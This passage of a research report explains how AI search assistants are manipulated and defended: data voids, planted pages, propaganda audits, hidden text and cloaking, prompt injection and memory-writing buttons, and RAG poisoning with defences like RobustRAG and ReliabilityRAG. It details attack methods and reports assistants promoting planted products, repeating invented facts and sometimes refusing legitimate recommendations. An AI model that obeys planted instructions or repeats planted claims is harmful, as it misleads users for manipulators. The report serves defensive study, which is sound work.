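The companies that run deep-research agents are well placed to help, because the agents' reliance on a small set of threads makes the attack practical but also limits what defenders need to watch. An attacker has to guess which threads an agent relies on, but the company can look them up in its own records. In the Cornell Tech tests, STORM had 163 recurring pages of user-generated content across 11 topics, few enough for paid staff to read. A company could check new comments on such pages first, wait a few days before using them, and confirm that a comment still exists before citing it. Attackers could move to less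 popular threads, but their comments would reach fewer questions.

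## Invented facts and propaganda on questions with few sources

A page on a subject nobody else has written about has no competition, unlike a comment planted in a Reddit thread. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" for a question that so few pages address that a handful of new ones can supply the answer.

### Why search engines never filled the gaps

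*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Searching for it mostly brought up pages that weather, property and directory services generate for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote a page about the place and did a little search engine optimization could have reached the first page of results. A better ranking algorithm wouldn't have prevented this, because an algorithm can only order the pages that exist, and if just one page answers a question, even a perfect ranking puts it first.

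Most data voids do no harm because hardly anyone searches for the terms involved. Manipulators therefore publish their pages first and then get people to search for a term, for example by repeating it on talk radio or adding it to Wikipedia articles. The weedkiller manufacturer could invent a "Root-Safe Index", publish a page on which its own product scores highest, and print the name on every bottle. Shoppers who looked it up would find only the manufacturer's explanation.

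News events also create sudden demand for information. Few people had ever searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town and the gunman to "Antifa", the anti-fascist movement, and their posts influenced the first page of search results. Newsweek then ran the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media", which search engines cut off after "Murders".

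Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages doesn't work, because new ones can easily take their place while nothing better exists. Adding good pages helps, but manipulators can switch to another search phrase. Dylann Roof found a white supremacist website by searching for "black on white crime" before he murdered nine people in Charleston in 2015. After journalists covered this, searches for the phrase returned a wider range of pages, and white nationalists began to promote a different phrase.

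On an ordinary results page, a searcher can at least see how little there is, but an AI search assistant's single answer hides this.

### The hot dog champion

In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with little traffic. The article described an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked Germain first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. Almost nobody had been searching for the subject, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. Germain also wrote about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for them, Google's AI Overview returned praise for two officers who don't exist.

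Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the hot dog title with an article about a later contest, but the AI still named Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because the BBC's story and several blog posts had repeated the original claim by then, even though the BBC's story said it was false. If so, the debunking helped fill the void with the false answer, much as Newsweek's headline did. The episode also suggests that the first person to fill a void has an advantage, though it is only one anecdote.

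Google changed its spam policy in May 2026, after the BBC's investigation, and said the change only clarified existing rules (Ticong, 2026, *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*). The policy gives Google grounds to remove a planted page, but once the page is gone, the question would still have no good answer.

### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten AI search assistants, four from the English-language web and six from the Chinese-language web. They invented the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced cavitation (the formation of bubbles) in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. After checking that the assistants gave no specific information about it, in April 2026 they posted articles about it on nine sites that are open to public posting and often cited by assistants, including Medium,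 YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. They then asked each assistant five questions a day.

Eight of the ten assistants cited the articles within a week, including all four English-language ones. The researchers did the same with an invented ergonomic keyboard and with the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added an invented statistic. The table shows how often the English-language assistants cited the articles, and how often their answers contained one of the distinctive details planted in the articles about the protocol. Each percentage covers the period starting on the day the assistant first cited an article on that topic.

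| Assistant | Protocol: cited | Protocol: detail repeated | Programmers: cited | Keyboard: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 93.7% | 53.3% | Never | Never |
| Google AI | 45.5% | 6.1% | Never | Never |
| Perplexity | 37.1% | 0% | 11.4% | Never |
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 10.0% | Never | Never |

Leaving out the days before the first citation makes the attack look stronger. The researchers collected 1,004 answers over the full week. If these were split evenly among the topics, the ten assistants together cited the planted articles in about 39% of answers about the protocol, 9% about the keyboard and 5% about programmers.

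The programmer topic probably did badly because people had already written so much about it. The keyboard result is harder to explain, since the keyboard was as fictional as the protocol, but a likely reason is the type of question. The researchers began by asking what the protocol was, which only their own articles could answer. They asked about the keyboard as a shopper would, comparing products and deciding what to buy, and many real pages give that advice. Liu and colleagues caution that the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together, so they can't isolate the cause.

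They also repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, and nine of them got into at least one assistant's answers. The assistants cited the planted posts in 32.4% of 2,100 answers. The three subjects with the lowest rates were household products, namely a smart door latch, a toy and a scented storage box. The assistants never cited the posts about the box, apparently because they misread its name. Three products are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the explanation that shopping questions already have many competing pages. The weedkiller manufacturer would therefore find it easier to define its Root-Safe Index than to get an unknown product into answers about the best weedkiller.

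The choice of site mattered too. In a separate test with little-known travel destinations, 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site drew no citations within a week, whereas Germain's personal site was cited within a day. The destinations were real places with other pages about them, and the researchers had already posted a competing article on a site that assistants tend to cite. A journalist's website may also have a better reputation than a new blog.

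The researchers deleted the articles on the eleventh day, but four days later Doubao, an assistant from ByteDance, was still citing the ones about the protocol. In another test, they paid a vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and Doubao was repeating details from them an hour later.

### One source that looks like two

6 Nimmt! is a real card game with no world championship. In a blog post, Stoner describes inventing one and claiming to have won it. Stoner registered 6nimmt.com for about $12 and put up an AI-written press release about a victory in Munich in January 2025. Stoner then added a paragraph about the championship to Wikipedia's article on the game, citing the press release. This took about twenty minutes. Several leading language models then named Stoner as the champion.

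An assistant that finds both pages sees an encyclopedia and an announcement that agree, although Stoner wrote both. Wikipedia's citation makes the claim look checked, but it points to a page by the person who invented the claim. When Chen, Ren and colleagues planted several seemingly independent sources, they found that apparent agreement helps an attacker.

The Wikipedia edit dated from early 2025 and stayed up until Stoner published the blog post, then disappeared within minutes. On an article that few people watch, an attacker doesn't need the careful timing that Carlini and colleagues described, because the edit may last through many snapshots. Stoner expects models trained on snapshots containing the edit to have learned the championship claim, but the test didn't distinguish what the models had learned in training from what they had just looked up.

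### Three measurements of Russian propaganda

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people read them. The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming".

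The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. NewsGuard tested them on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Whether an answer linked to one depended heavily on the question.

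| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard | Did Azov fighters burn an effigy of Trump? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims from Pravda stories | Did a Russian missile kill NATO generals in Sumy? | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids were a better explanation than grooming. The chatbots linked to Pravda mainly when more reliable sources had not covered the details.

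In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a third measurement, *GEO for Geopolitics*, which used propaganda from the Foundation to Battle Injustice rather than the Pravda network. The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles, according to Euronews (2026). Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded this fake human rights organization in 2021, and both the US and the EU have sanctioned it. Miller, who co-wrote the report, gives its main result in *AI Manipulation*: 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models failed the test. The models were Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Mistral, and the prompts were in three languages, according to a Spanish blog post by TIC's en la Web, *El SEO ya tiene sucesor y tu chatbot es el objetivo* (2026).

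| Study | Claims tested | Chatbots | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 10 | Repeating a false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, some obscure and some widely covered | 4 | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice | 5 | Repeating or legitimizing a narrative | 16.6% |

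### Why the rates differ

These percentages all come from questions that researchers chose because they might cause trouble, so none measures how often an ordinary user gets propaganda from a chatbot. The choice of questions strongly affects the result. If Alyukov and colleagues had asked only about widely covered claims, they would have found no Pravda links.

The studies also worded their prompts and scored the answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The Demos study counted answers that "legitimized" a narrative, which is broader than confirming it. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a sarcastic critique of the Demos report, accepts that chatbots go along with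 about one in six leading questions, but argues that this doesn't prove Russia built the websites to influence AI.

The lower rate comes from 416 answers to only 13 questions, so one unusual question could shift it noticeably. The rate also depends on which chatbots were tested. Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers and accounted for 14 of the 21 failures, and NewsGuard's average included six chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues didn't test.

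Time may also have mattered. A void can close once fact-checkers write about a false story, and NewsGuard's audit drew attention to the stories it used. In an informal test in November 2025, described by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot said two claims from NewsGuard's audit were false and linked to fact-checks.

### Retrieval or training?

A link to a Pravda site is evidence that the chatbot retrieved a page, but it is little evidence of what the model learned in training. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers with such links, and those 28 made up more than a quarter of all its answers. Gemini made the most false statements but never linked to Pravda. Its errors could have come from its training data, from pages it read without citing, or from guessing, since the prompts required a yes or no answer.

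The study is therefore better evidence about retrieval than about grooming through training data. To test training, researchers could ask the same questions with web search turned off, or compare models trained before and after the network began publishing. The Demos report is also about retrieval, since Miller describes a method that works on the live web without changing the model. An invented fact resembles the trigger in the 250-document experiment because no other text contradicts it. But none of these studies shows that a model learned an invented fact from planted pages.

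Data voids and deliberate manipulation aren't really competing explanations. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes LLM grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does this on purpose, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes this broadly will fill some voids without intending to. Lawfare similarly distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems from false stories that spread widely enough to appear in search results anyway. An assistant needs the same protection in both cases.

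### What an assistant could do about a void

The simplest remedy is to tell users when a question has few sources. Google already shows warning banners for some data voids, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines pass these warnings on to chatbots, though they note that search engines apply them inconsistently. Such a warning doesn't require anyone to decide whether a claim is true, but someone has to decide how few sources are too few. Germain's lone hot dog page would be an easy case, but a story copied across 150 Pravda sites is harder because it looks well covered.

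An assistant should therefore count independent origins instead of pages. It could check whether citations lead back to the same source and whether pages share phrases. Stoner suggests distrusting a recent addition to Wikipedia if its only source is a domain registered at about the same time. For 6 Nimmt!, this would have taken one extra page visit and one lookup of the registration date. An attacker could evade these checks by buying an older domain and rewording the text. Formal methods for counting agreeing sources don't help much if the attacker wrote all of them.

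Requiring two independent sources for everything would also exclude a lot of true information. A village shop's website may be the only source for its opening hours, and an assistant can reasonably believe it about those, but it is a poor source for the claim that the shop is the best in the county. The requirement makes most sense for rankings, awards, safety claims and accusations, where the author has a motive to lie.

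When a claim fails that test, the assistant can decline to answer. This is sensible for medical or financial questions, but it penalizes anything new or obscure, such as the real add-ons Claude rejected in the tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues. Often it would be better to answer and say where the information comes from. An assistant could explain that the Root-Safe Index appears only on the website of a company that sells weedkiller. Users would still get the information, along with the clue they would have seen by visiting the page.

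Warnings about particular sites also take little effort, but chatbots have used them poorly. Of the thirty answers that linked to Pravda sites without using them to support a false claim, only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About ten presented the sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports". An operator could easily block all 150 domains, but the network copies its stories from elsewhere, so the same claims could still arrive from the original sites or from new domains.

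Filling the void with reliable pages is the most lasting remedy, and Golebiewski and boyd recommend it, as do Alyukov and colleagues. The work falls mainly to journalists and researchers, who can't write about a term like the Root-Safe Index until somebody invents it. Search companies could help by watching for sudden jumps in searches. Searches for Sutherland Springs, for example, rose from almost nothing within a day, while reliable pages about the town were still scarce. A company that spots such a jump could alert newsrooms and attach a warning to its AI answers until better sources appear.

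## Hidden text, cloaking and instructions addressed to the model

Spammers have also long written text for machines alone, unlike Germain's hot dog article or a planted Reddit comment, which anyone who opens it can read. Hidden text is in a page's code but invisible on the screen, for example because it is white on a white background or far off the edge of the page. Cloaking, one of the tactics in SEO-Bench, shows a search engine's crawler a different page from the one visitors see. In one of Google's examples, the crawler gets a page about travel destinations while visitors get one about discount drugs.

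### Rendering a page and fetching it twice

A search engine can find hidden text by rendering the page, which means running its code as a browser does and working out the position, size and colour of every element. It can then ignore words that nobody could see. However, rendering doesn't show why text is hidden. Google allows menus that unfold when clicked and descriptions for blind people's screen readers, so a rule against all invisible text would penalise honest sites.

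Rendering doesn't catch cloaking, because the crawler never receives the page that people see. *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) describes a Google result that seemed to be about a celebrity's Twitter account. Clicking on it led to a fake antivirus scam. When the researchers returned disguised as a crawler, the site sent them to its harmless home page. Cloaking sites can recognize a crawler by the name it declares or its network address.

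The standard way to detect cloaking, which Wang and colleagues credit to Wu and Davison, is to fetch a page once as a crawler and once as a browser, then compare the copies. Pages also change between visits for innocent reasons, such as rotating advertisements, so a good detector has to allow for that.

*Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) studied ten cloaking programs, priced from $167 to $13,188. Three of them used the same list of 54,166 crawler addresses, which cost $350 a year and was updated twice a day. A search engine therefore has to make some of its visits from addresses that cloakers don't know.

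The researchers then fetched pages under 11 browser profiles, including phones, home connections and a simple crawler. On 94,946 labelled pages, their software was right 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest pages. They then ran the software on 135,577 search results and advertisements for products that attract spammers, such as luxury goods and weight-loss supplements. It found cloaking against Google's crawler in 11.7% of the top 100 search results and 4.9% of the advertisements. If it wrongly flagged honest pages at the same rate as in the test, about 7% of the flagged search results and 18% of the flagged advertisements were honest. Cloaking is much less common in ordinary searches. Invernizzi and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that only 2.2% of Google searches for trending terms returned any cloaked pages.

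### From indexing words to obeying them

A search engine that misses hidden text may rank a page too high, but a language model may follow instructions in that text. An AI assistant receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved pages as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are commands. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in text that a model will read. The weedkiller manufacturer could hide an instruction on its product page for AI systems to recommend only its brand.

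Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, showed that instructions addressed to the model worked on the commercial assistants of early 2024. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news on their own domain and added instructions to some of them. They then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to search the domain and make recommendations. An instruction raised Bing's recommendation rate for an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras from established brands. When only invented cameras competed, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera whose page contained an instruction as a similar camera whose page did not. Bing had always recommended both before the attack, so the instruction worked by making Bing recommend the competing camera less often.

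Real customers wouldn't tell an assistant to search a particular researcher's domain, so Nestaas and colleagues also added an instruction to their group's GitHub page. The page already ranked in the top five results for the group's domain name, and the instruction influenced Bing, Perplexity and GPT-4o even though the question didn't mention GitHub.

An instruction on one site can also promote another site. This worked at most 25% of the time on Bing, but in 80% of the successful attacks the answer didn't mention the page with the instruction. The weedkiller manufacturer could use a page with no visible connection to the company and deny any involvement.

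Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024, so these success rates don't describe current products.

### When every seller does it

In another experiment, four products competed and the researchers varied how many of their pages contained instructions. They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by attacking but all of them end up worse off if everyone does. One of their charts appears to show how a seller's recommendation rate changes when that seller joins in:

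| Rivals already attacking | Bing Copilot | Perplexity with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | −5 points |
| 1 | +32 points | +17 points |
| 2 | +28 points | −7 points |
| 3 | −16 points | −99 points |

The first seller to attack on Bing gains nothing in absolute terms, probably because Bing already recommended almost every product, but it pushes its rivals down. A second seller can then recover 32 points by attacking too. When all four sellers attack, they do worse than if none had.

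The paper concludes that a seller has a reason to attack however many rivals already do, because attacking improves its position relative to theirs. But the last row suggests that a seller who cares about its own sales may have a reason not to. On Perplexity, the fourth seller to attack lost 99 points, so Claude must have been recommending its product almost every time while it was the only honest one. Claude often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks. Sellers have a reason to stop attacking if an assistant rejects products promoted this way.

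### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many assistants now have a memory, where they keep notes about the user between conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to add favorable notes about themselves. They put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

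Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. All were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot.

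Rendering and double fetching can't stop this tactic, because the instruction is in the link and arrives as if the user had typed it. If the instruction succeeds, it also stays in the assistant's memory after the company removes the button. Microsoft advises people to check where such links lead and to review their assistant's saved memories. An assistant could instead ask for confirmation before it saves anything from a prefilled request, which would add one click for the user.

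### Hidden instructions on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. After checking the matches, it reported instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight in a million. Adding results from two services that scan the internet for servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Only 1,521 of these were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for example by promoting a product or demanding a positive review. Many more were meant to disrupt AI systems or stop them from copying content. The search would have missed promotional instructions that avoid the usual phrases, so the true number is probably higher.

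About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in the code. Many others used the same tricks as old search spam:

| How the page hid the text | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Colour too close to the background | 2,397 | 54 |
| Another element on top | 1,860 | 37 |
| Outside the visible area | 1,802 | 131 |
| Tiny letters | 1,358 | 11 |
| Tiny containers | 851 | 27 |
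| Display switched off | 281 | 18 |

Some instructions appear in more than one row. The colour test was also strict. It used the minimum contrast that accessibility guidelines recommend, but many people can read text with slightly less contrast.

The instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 tests in which 13 models summarized pages containing such instructions. Smaller models given the page as plain text complied most often, at 8%. Compliance was 0.2–1.1% when the page's structure was preserved, probably because the structure marks a line as part of a comment or a hidden element. In plain text, a hidden line can look like any other sentence.

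Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and found mostly crude attempts at prompt injection, some by businesses promoting themselves. Instructions meant to steal data or destroy files increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the number of pages. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection, so a corpus builder who deleted every page with a suspicious phrase would mainly remove those articles.

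### What rendering costs

An assistant that renders pages and gives its model only the visible text would block most of these instructions. It would also lose some useful text, such as the contents of collapsed menus, unless it opened them first.

Khodayari and colleagues allowed each page 30 seconds to finish loading. At that rate, rendering the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl would take about 2,000 years of browser time, or about ten weeks with 10,000 browsers. An assistant could render twenty pages at once, but half a minute is a long wait for an answer. A search engine that has already rendered the pages could supply the visible text much faster.

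Hidden text is also harder for corpus builders to detect, because Common Crawl mainly archives a page's code and not the separate style files that may hide its text. Instructions are less of a risk to them, since a model in training learns to predict the text and isn't being asked to carry it out. Hidden claims about a product would still matter as much as visible ones.

### Pages served only to AI agents

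The cloaked pages in SEO-Bench almost never reached AI answers, but their owners had built them to fool Google. A site can also show different content to an AI assistant, because assistants usually declare their names when they fetch pages. Chen, Chen and Karray looked for this on 4,705 popular sites in October 2026 (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). They compared what each site sent to an ordinary Chrome browser with what it sent to a client using the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher. Both got the same content on 74% of the sites, while 5% sent the second client altered content and 21% refused it.

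7.2% of sites looked different even between two Chrome visits, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers used repeated Chrome visits to learn how much each page normally changes. This reduced false alarms to 0.9% of sites while still catching 97% of the changes they planted on test pages.

Most of the altered pages weren't aimed at AI, since 2.9% of sites also altered their content for an unknown bot. Only four sites sent AI agents text that was addressed to the agents and missing from the browser's copy. Three of these offered technical documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, added text sponsored by a bank, which it didn't send to browsers or to a visitor claiming to be Google's crawler.

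Sites can also address AI systems openly. About 17% of the domains publish an llms.txt file, which describes a site for language models, and around 70 sites use the file to tell models how to describe the site or which products to recommend. In tests, such a directive raised the share of compliant answers by about 7 percentage points, even when the researchers warned the model not to trust the text. Double fetching can show that a site has a separate version for AI, but not whether that version is deceptive. The assistant would do better to treat that version as the company's own advertising.

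The test probably missed some cloaking, because the researchers couldn't send requests from AI companies' own addresses. Cloakers once paid $350 a year for a list of search crawlers' addresses, while several AI companies publish theirs for free. An assistant would have to visit a second time from an unlisted address, posing as a browser, to catch a site that uses those lists. Chen, Chen and Karray recommend that assistants also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the copy served to the assistant. Because pages normally vary between fetches, this takes at least three fetches per page, or at least 60 for an answer based on 20 pages. Many site owners would also object to a bot that disguises itself after they have refused it.

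### Claims in plain sight

Neither defence affects text that people can see. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, compared visible and hidden tactics on two recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked the models for recommendations, such as the best restaurants in a city, and saved the pages the models retrieved. A separate copy of Sonnet 5 then edited one page, while the others stayed the same, to promote a business that was missing from the answer or at the bottom of the list. It had up to 20 attempts and could see the result of each.

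The business never came first in 160 runs with unedited pages. In the full comparison of tactics, visible claims that it was the best put it first in 10 of 12 trials, but visible instructions did so in only 2. The instructions had almost no effect on Sonnet 5, which suggests that protection against commands doesn't protect a model against persuasion.

Claims in a page's metadata, the hidden lines where the keywords tag used to appear, reached first place in 9 of 16 trials. Anthropic's fetching tool passes this metadata to the model, so the old meta tag trick can work again. Giving the model only the visible text would prevent this.

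The trials covered few questions, and the edited page was always among the sources, so they don't show how often a live search would return such a page. When successful edits were tried again in fresh sessions, they put the business first 94% of the time with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet.

A filter can't remove every favourable claim, because honest businesses make them too. Nestaas and colleagues point out that text closely matching the user's question readily sways a model's answers, and matching text to searches is standard SEO advice. If the weedkiller manufacturer writes "the safest weedkiller for lawns" at the top of its page, every visitor can see the claim and a double fetch will find nothing wrong.

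## Ranking and filtering defences for retrieved pages

An assistant that can't verify a page's claim can still compare the claim with other retrieved pages. Some defences take a vote among the pages before the model writes its answer, and others drop pages that look manipulated. Researchers developed most of these defences for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from retrieved text, as AI search assistants do.

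### Five passages among 2.7 million

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gave the problem its standard form. An attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook, then writes a few passages. Each passage must resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and must lead a model that reads nothing else to give the false answer. Zou and colleagues write a separate piece of text for each requirement and join the two.

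A simulated attacker added five passages per question to a collection of 2,681,468, and the model gave the attacker's false answer 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions. The attacker couldn't read the collection, query the model or use the retrieval software.

The attacker had to be able to add text to the collection. Zou and colleagues suggest that, for a collection built from Wikipedia, an attacker could use the well-timed edits that Carlini and colleagues described. On the open web anyone can publish a page, but a search engine may never return it. The retrieval software in these tests chose passages by how closely their meaning matched the question, without considering links or reputation. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often planted pages would reach an assistant through Google.

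The result also depends on what else the collection contains. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and seven defences. They got only 62% with the PoisonedRAG attack, probably because they used a different language model. They then kept the questions the same but added more passages with the correct answer. The table shows the results for PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AK, an attack designed to make each planted passage as persuasive as possible.

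| Collection | PoisonedRAG: false answer | PoisonedRAG: correct answer | CorruptRAG-AK: false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 27% | 88% |
| More correct passages | 11% | 65% | 50% |
| Many more correct passages | 3% | 89% | 20% |

In the original collection, the system usually found only one correct passage among its top five even without an attack, and during an attack the planted passages took nearly all five places. This is close to a data void, and adding good pages, the most lasting remedy for data voids, also worked here. It worked less well against CorruptRAG-AK, which still succeeded on a fifth of the questions in the largest collection.

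### Answering from each page separately

An ordinary assistant puts all the retrieved pages into one prompt, so a single planted page can affect how the model uses the others. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG. It divides the pages into groups of one or more and has the model answer the question from each group separately, so a planted page can spoil only its own group's answer.

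RobustRAG has two ways of combining the answers. The first extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages again. The second combines the answers as the model writes, by adding up the probabilities that each group of pages gives to every candidate for the next word. No group can give a word a probability above 1, so one planted page has limited influence on the total.

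For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that their defence, RobustRAG, keeps the answer correct whatever the planted pages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and an undefended system answered 69%. They could prove that the answer would stay correct under attack for 38% of the questions with RobustRAG, and for none with the undefended system. Most of the tests assumed that one passage in ten was planted.

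The proof requires knowing the correct answer and which pages are honest, so researchers can use it to measure the defence on test questions but not to check whether an answer given to a user is safe. The proof is also possible only when the honest pages that help answer the question outnumber the planted ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a person relying on the same pages couldn't answer accurately.

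### Keeping the largest set of pages that agree

A few keywords can name the highest mountain, but they lose most of the information a longer answer needs. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which pages to trust, then lets the model read those pages in full.

The method first gets an answer from each page and drops pages that don't address the question. A small language model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, which means up to 45 pairs for ten pages. The software tries every combination of pages to find the largest set whose answers don't contradict each other, which takes milliseconds for up to 20 pages. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. The model writes its final answer from the chosen set.

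The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini when one of ten pages contained an instruction to give a false answer. The RealtimeQA columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the biography columns show a quality score out of 100.

| Defence | RealtimeQA: no attack | RealtimeQA: planted page 1st | RealtimeQA: planted page 10th | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: planted page 1st | Biographies: planted page 10th |
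|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG keeps exactly the honest pages if fewer than half of the pages are planted, the honest pages all agree, and the contradiction checker never makes a mistake. For a checker that sometimes errs, Shen and colleagues prove only that when up to a fifth of the pages are planted, the chance of keeping a planted page shrinks rapidly as the number of pages grows. The proof gives no figure for ten pages. In simulations where the checker missed 20% or 40% of the contradictions between honest and planted pages, the method coped with about three planted pages in ten.

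The proof assumes that the checker's errors are independent. An attacker who finds wording that the checker misclassifies could cause the same error each time it compares the planted page with an honest one. Shen and colleagues tried one such wording, a planted instruction for the model to answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is false. The checker rarely flags that answer as contradicting "A".

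They tested it on a version of the method for longer lists, which draws 20 random pairs of pages, favouring higher-ranked ones, and compares the answers from the pairs. When the planted page ranked first of 50, it was among the selected pages for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for an ordinary planted page. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A.

However, an advertiser would be happy with "A or B". If the honest pages recommend one weedkiller and a manufacturer's planted page recommends both that one and its own, the pages don't contradict each other and the manufacturer's product can still be mentioned. Shen and colleagues expect the checker to catch promotions because they would change the answer, but it could easily miss a name added to a list of recommendations. The invented restaurant Sol Azteca got into Co-STORM's report in the same way.

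Even the 61% is much worse than expected in theory. If planted pages have a share η of the total weight, a random pair contains none of them with probability (1 − η)². For a share of 10%, about what the top page of 50 gets, this probability is 0.81. Shen and colleagues calculate that 20 pairs should then give a reliable answer at least 97.9% of the time. In the tests, however, many of the 50 pages didn't address the question, and discarding them left the planted page with a much larger share.

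### Three planted pages or six

Suppose someone asks how soon a dog can walk on a lawn after spraying. Honest pages say to wait until the lawn is dry, and pages planted by the weedkiller manufacturer say that the dog can go out immediately. If all ten retrieved pages answer the question and the checker makes no mistakes, ReliabilityRAG does the following:

| Planted pages | Honest pages | Contradicting pairs | Pages the model reads |
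|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 21 | The 7 honest pages |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | Whichever five include the top-ranked page |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | The 6 planted pages |

RobustRAG would similarly find "dry" in seven answers and "immediately" in three, or "dry" in four and "immediately" in six. If the honest pages lose the vote, ReliabilityRAG is worse than no defence because it removes all of them. An undefended assistant would have received the four pages advising people to wait, and might have mentioned them.

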